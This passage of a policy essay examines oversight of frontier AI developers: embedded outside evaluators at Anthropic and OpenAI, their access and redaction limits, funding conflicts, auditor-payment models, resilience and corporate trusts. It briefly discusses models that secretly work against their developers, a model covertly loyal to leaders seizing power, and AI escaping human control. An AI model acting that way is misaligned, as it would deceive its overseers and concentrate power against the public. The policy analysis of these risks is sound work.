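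People who fear losing control of AI have reason to worry about breaking up a frontier developer, because two companies would then have its most dangerous model and a reason to race each other. Antitrust enforcement against cloud companies or chip makers should worry them much less. For example, separating Amazon's data centres from its investments in AI developers would make those developers less dependent on Amazon without creating another frontier model.

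### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with an employee's access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators' purpose is to read the private material and tell the public what they conclude.

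These are the arrangements the two companies had announced by mid-November:

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with no veto, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
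| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
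| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | General lessons, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest. Six METR staff have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic compares such evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The main difference is that bank examiners answer to the government, and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

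The companies did not offer these rights at once. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, which suggests that an evaluator with a good reputation has some bargaining power.

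OpenAI's programme is much narrower than what Altman promised. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. They can't publish what they learn in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way, although they may tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not leave such decisions to the company. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators themselves announced the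 terms the article criticises.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a voluntary first step but notes that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information with outsiders. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and they said the structure would make it easy to hide things. Whether or not the firings were fair, other employees may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

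Apollo's question could also miss a model built to help a company's leaders seize power. A model secretly loyal to those leaders would be doing exactly what its developers intended, so a test for models that work against their developers might pass it. 80,000 Hours thinks audits for hidden loyalties are among the more promising protections against extreme concentration of power, but a company's leaders would have to allow a check for their own misconduct.

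### What Anthropic redacted

An earlier project shows how much redaction can matter. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's private data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

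Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could state their main conclusions about risk freely, and they listed the kinds of evidence they had to omit. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

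He is probably right about the roadmap, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An evaluator can inform the public about a company without reducing that company's advantage. This may satisfy someone who fears loss of control, but it does not help a new company compete.

### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

Dario Amodei's September essay named METR as a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative replied that METR claims to take no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president.

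METR states that it is funded by donations, and that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR accepts no funding from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. The newspaper's list of donors includes Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI's dangers. Those links fit the magazine's claim about Open Philanthropy but don't confirm it. METR's statement doesn't contradict the accusation, because Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, although one of its founders now works for an AI company.

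METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, has acknowledged such problems, writing in an undated post among *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then willing to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half of its funding. By September 2026 METR was refusing all such donations, according to Infobae. Barnes and several of her colleagues have also worked at the companies they now evaluate, which is hard to avoid because few people outside those companies have seen a frontier model being trained.

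METR's publications are the best reply to the accusation. Its finding that Anthropic had doubled the pace of its research came out while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that. The evidence isn't perfect, since a company about to sell shares may not mind a report that its research is speeding up. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to continue, which gives the company more influence over METR than Karnofsky's marriage does.

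Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce is now evaluating OpenAI, and its largest disclosed group of industry donors works for OpenAI's main competitor. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work. A joint investment on this scale is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own position that an evaluator should not depend on it financially or operationally.

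### Who should choose and pay evaluators

Most of these conflicts arise because a company picks its own evaluator. One option in Amodei's June proposal, which he calls a "regulatory markets" approach, was for the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, which would test models against official standards. Private firms might hire specialists faster than an agency could and try out better tests. But developers who could choose their evaluator would have a reason to choose the most lenient one.

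Amodei takes aviation as his model for AI, but aviation is also a warning about letting companies certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Economists including Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Judging whether a model has hidden aims is much harder than measuring smoke,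 so AI evaluators would make more honest mistakes, but they would have the same incentives.

A central fund could also keep the cost of evaluation from burdening newcomers. If each developer paid 0.1% of its revenue, a company earning $50 billion would contribute $50 million and a start-up earning $5 million would contribute $5,000. The start-up would still have to wait, because few people can do the evaluations. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed forbidding evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave even fewer evaluators for a start-up that can't sell its product until someone has tested it. A licensing system would therefore need either deadlines, with developers allowed to proceed if the evaluators missed them, or enough public money to train many more evaluators.

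### Stronger defences throughout society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They therefore want "a broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment is only one part, and consider resilience the most neglected part. A resilient society can absorb attacks and mistakes. Its hospitals keep backups that an intruder can't reach, its power companies can run the grid by hand, and its DNA suppliers check what customers are ordering.

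These measures don't require anyone to decide who may build AI, so they don't protect incumbents from competition. They also work against models from any country, including ones an American licence could never cover. And they remain useful if a company's own system escapes, because a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether a person or an AI carried it out.

The usual objection is that defences aren't enough against some attacks. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts and society's defences stop 99% of them. If the attempts are bank frauds, ten succeed, and the bank can refund the victims. If they are attempts to release a pandemic virus, one success may be enough to kill millions. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares vaccines with software fixes. Preparing is still worthwhile, because better ventilation and stocks of masks would slow any virus, including one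 that nobody designed. But defences alone can't justify publishing a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

People also disagree about how much time society has to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also report that when AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding about Anthropic is evidence against their view, though it covers well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress has been rapid. If AI does begin to improve itself quickly, institutions that need ten years to replace their computer systems will not be ready. Delaying the release of a dangerous model would then be useful mainly for the repairs made in the meantime, as with Project Glasswing.

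Efforts to build resilience can also make banks and hospitals dependent on the companies that sell frontier models, if they have to buy those models to defend themselves. Public money for open security tools would reduce this dependence but not remove it.

### Checks inside the companies

Some companies have tried to limit their own power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can choose a majority of its board. The trust is meant to give the company directors who can put safety ahead of profit because they don't answer to investors. This arrangement doesn't burden competitors or require a new law.

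An obvious weakness of Anthropic's trust is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust also governs only one company, and its members choose their own successors. If they restrained Anthropic, a few unelected people would be making decisions that affect everyone. That is better than having investors make those decisions, but it isn't what most people mean by democratic control.

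Such a check has already failed at OpenAI. Its nonprofit board had full legal power over the company and dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

80,000 Hours warns more generally that powerful people may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, argue that competition makes the problem worse, because each company can act responsibly by its own standards while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. They ask why firms that gain from moving first should decide when a capability is too dangerous to release. A trust can change a company's intentions but can't stop a competitor from going ahead. It is still worth having, because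 outside evaluators see more when the board wants them to.

### Remedies that force a choice

Most of these remedies have a version that all three positions could accept and another that would divide them:

| Remedy | Version that all three could accept | Version that forces a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies pay for harm done by systems they run | Developers also pay for what strangers do with published weights |
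| Public computing | Independent researchers test models and study safety | Researchers train and publish new frontier models |
| Equal terms | Suppliers publish their terms and can refuse customers for stated safety reasons | Suppliers must sell their strongest hacking tools to anyone |
| Competition enforcement | Authorities act against exclusive cloud contracts and disguised takeovers | Courts split a frontier developer into competitors |
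| Evaluators | A public body assigns them, and they publish what they find | A bad result blocks a release, including a release of weights |
| Resilience | Governments pay for better defences | Governments rely on defences and stop restricting access |

The acceptable versions are weaker, but a government could adopt all six without licensing anybody. It would still know more about frontier models, customers could leave their suppliers more easily, and attacks would do less damage.

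These measures would not settle what to do about a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Publishing its weights would be irreversible, but if only a few companies may run it, everyone else depends on them for its benefits, which might include a cure for a disease. Many supporters of open access accept an exception for such models, but somebody then has to decide which models qualify.

People also have to choose how many frontier developers they want. Having fewer could reduce the risk of an AI system escaping human control, but it would leave more power with each company. Public ownership or strict supervision might make a small number of developers more tolerable, though either would give more power to governments, which can also misuse AI.

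A joint limit on the pace of AI development divides people in a similar way, even if the government sets it, publishes it and gives it an end date. Someone who thinks a slower race is the only protection against losing control of AI will probably accept the remaining risk of a cartel, but Doctorow has no reason to accept it, because he regards loss of control as a scare story.
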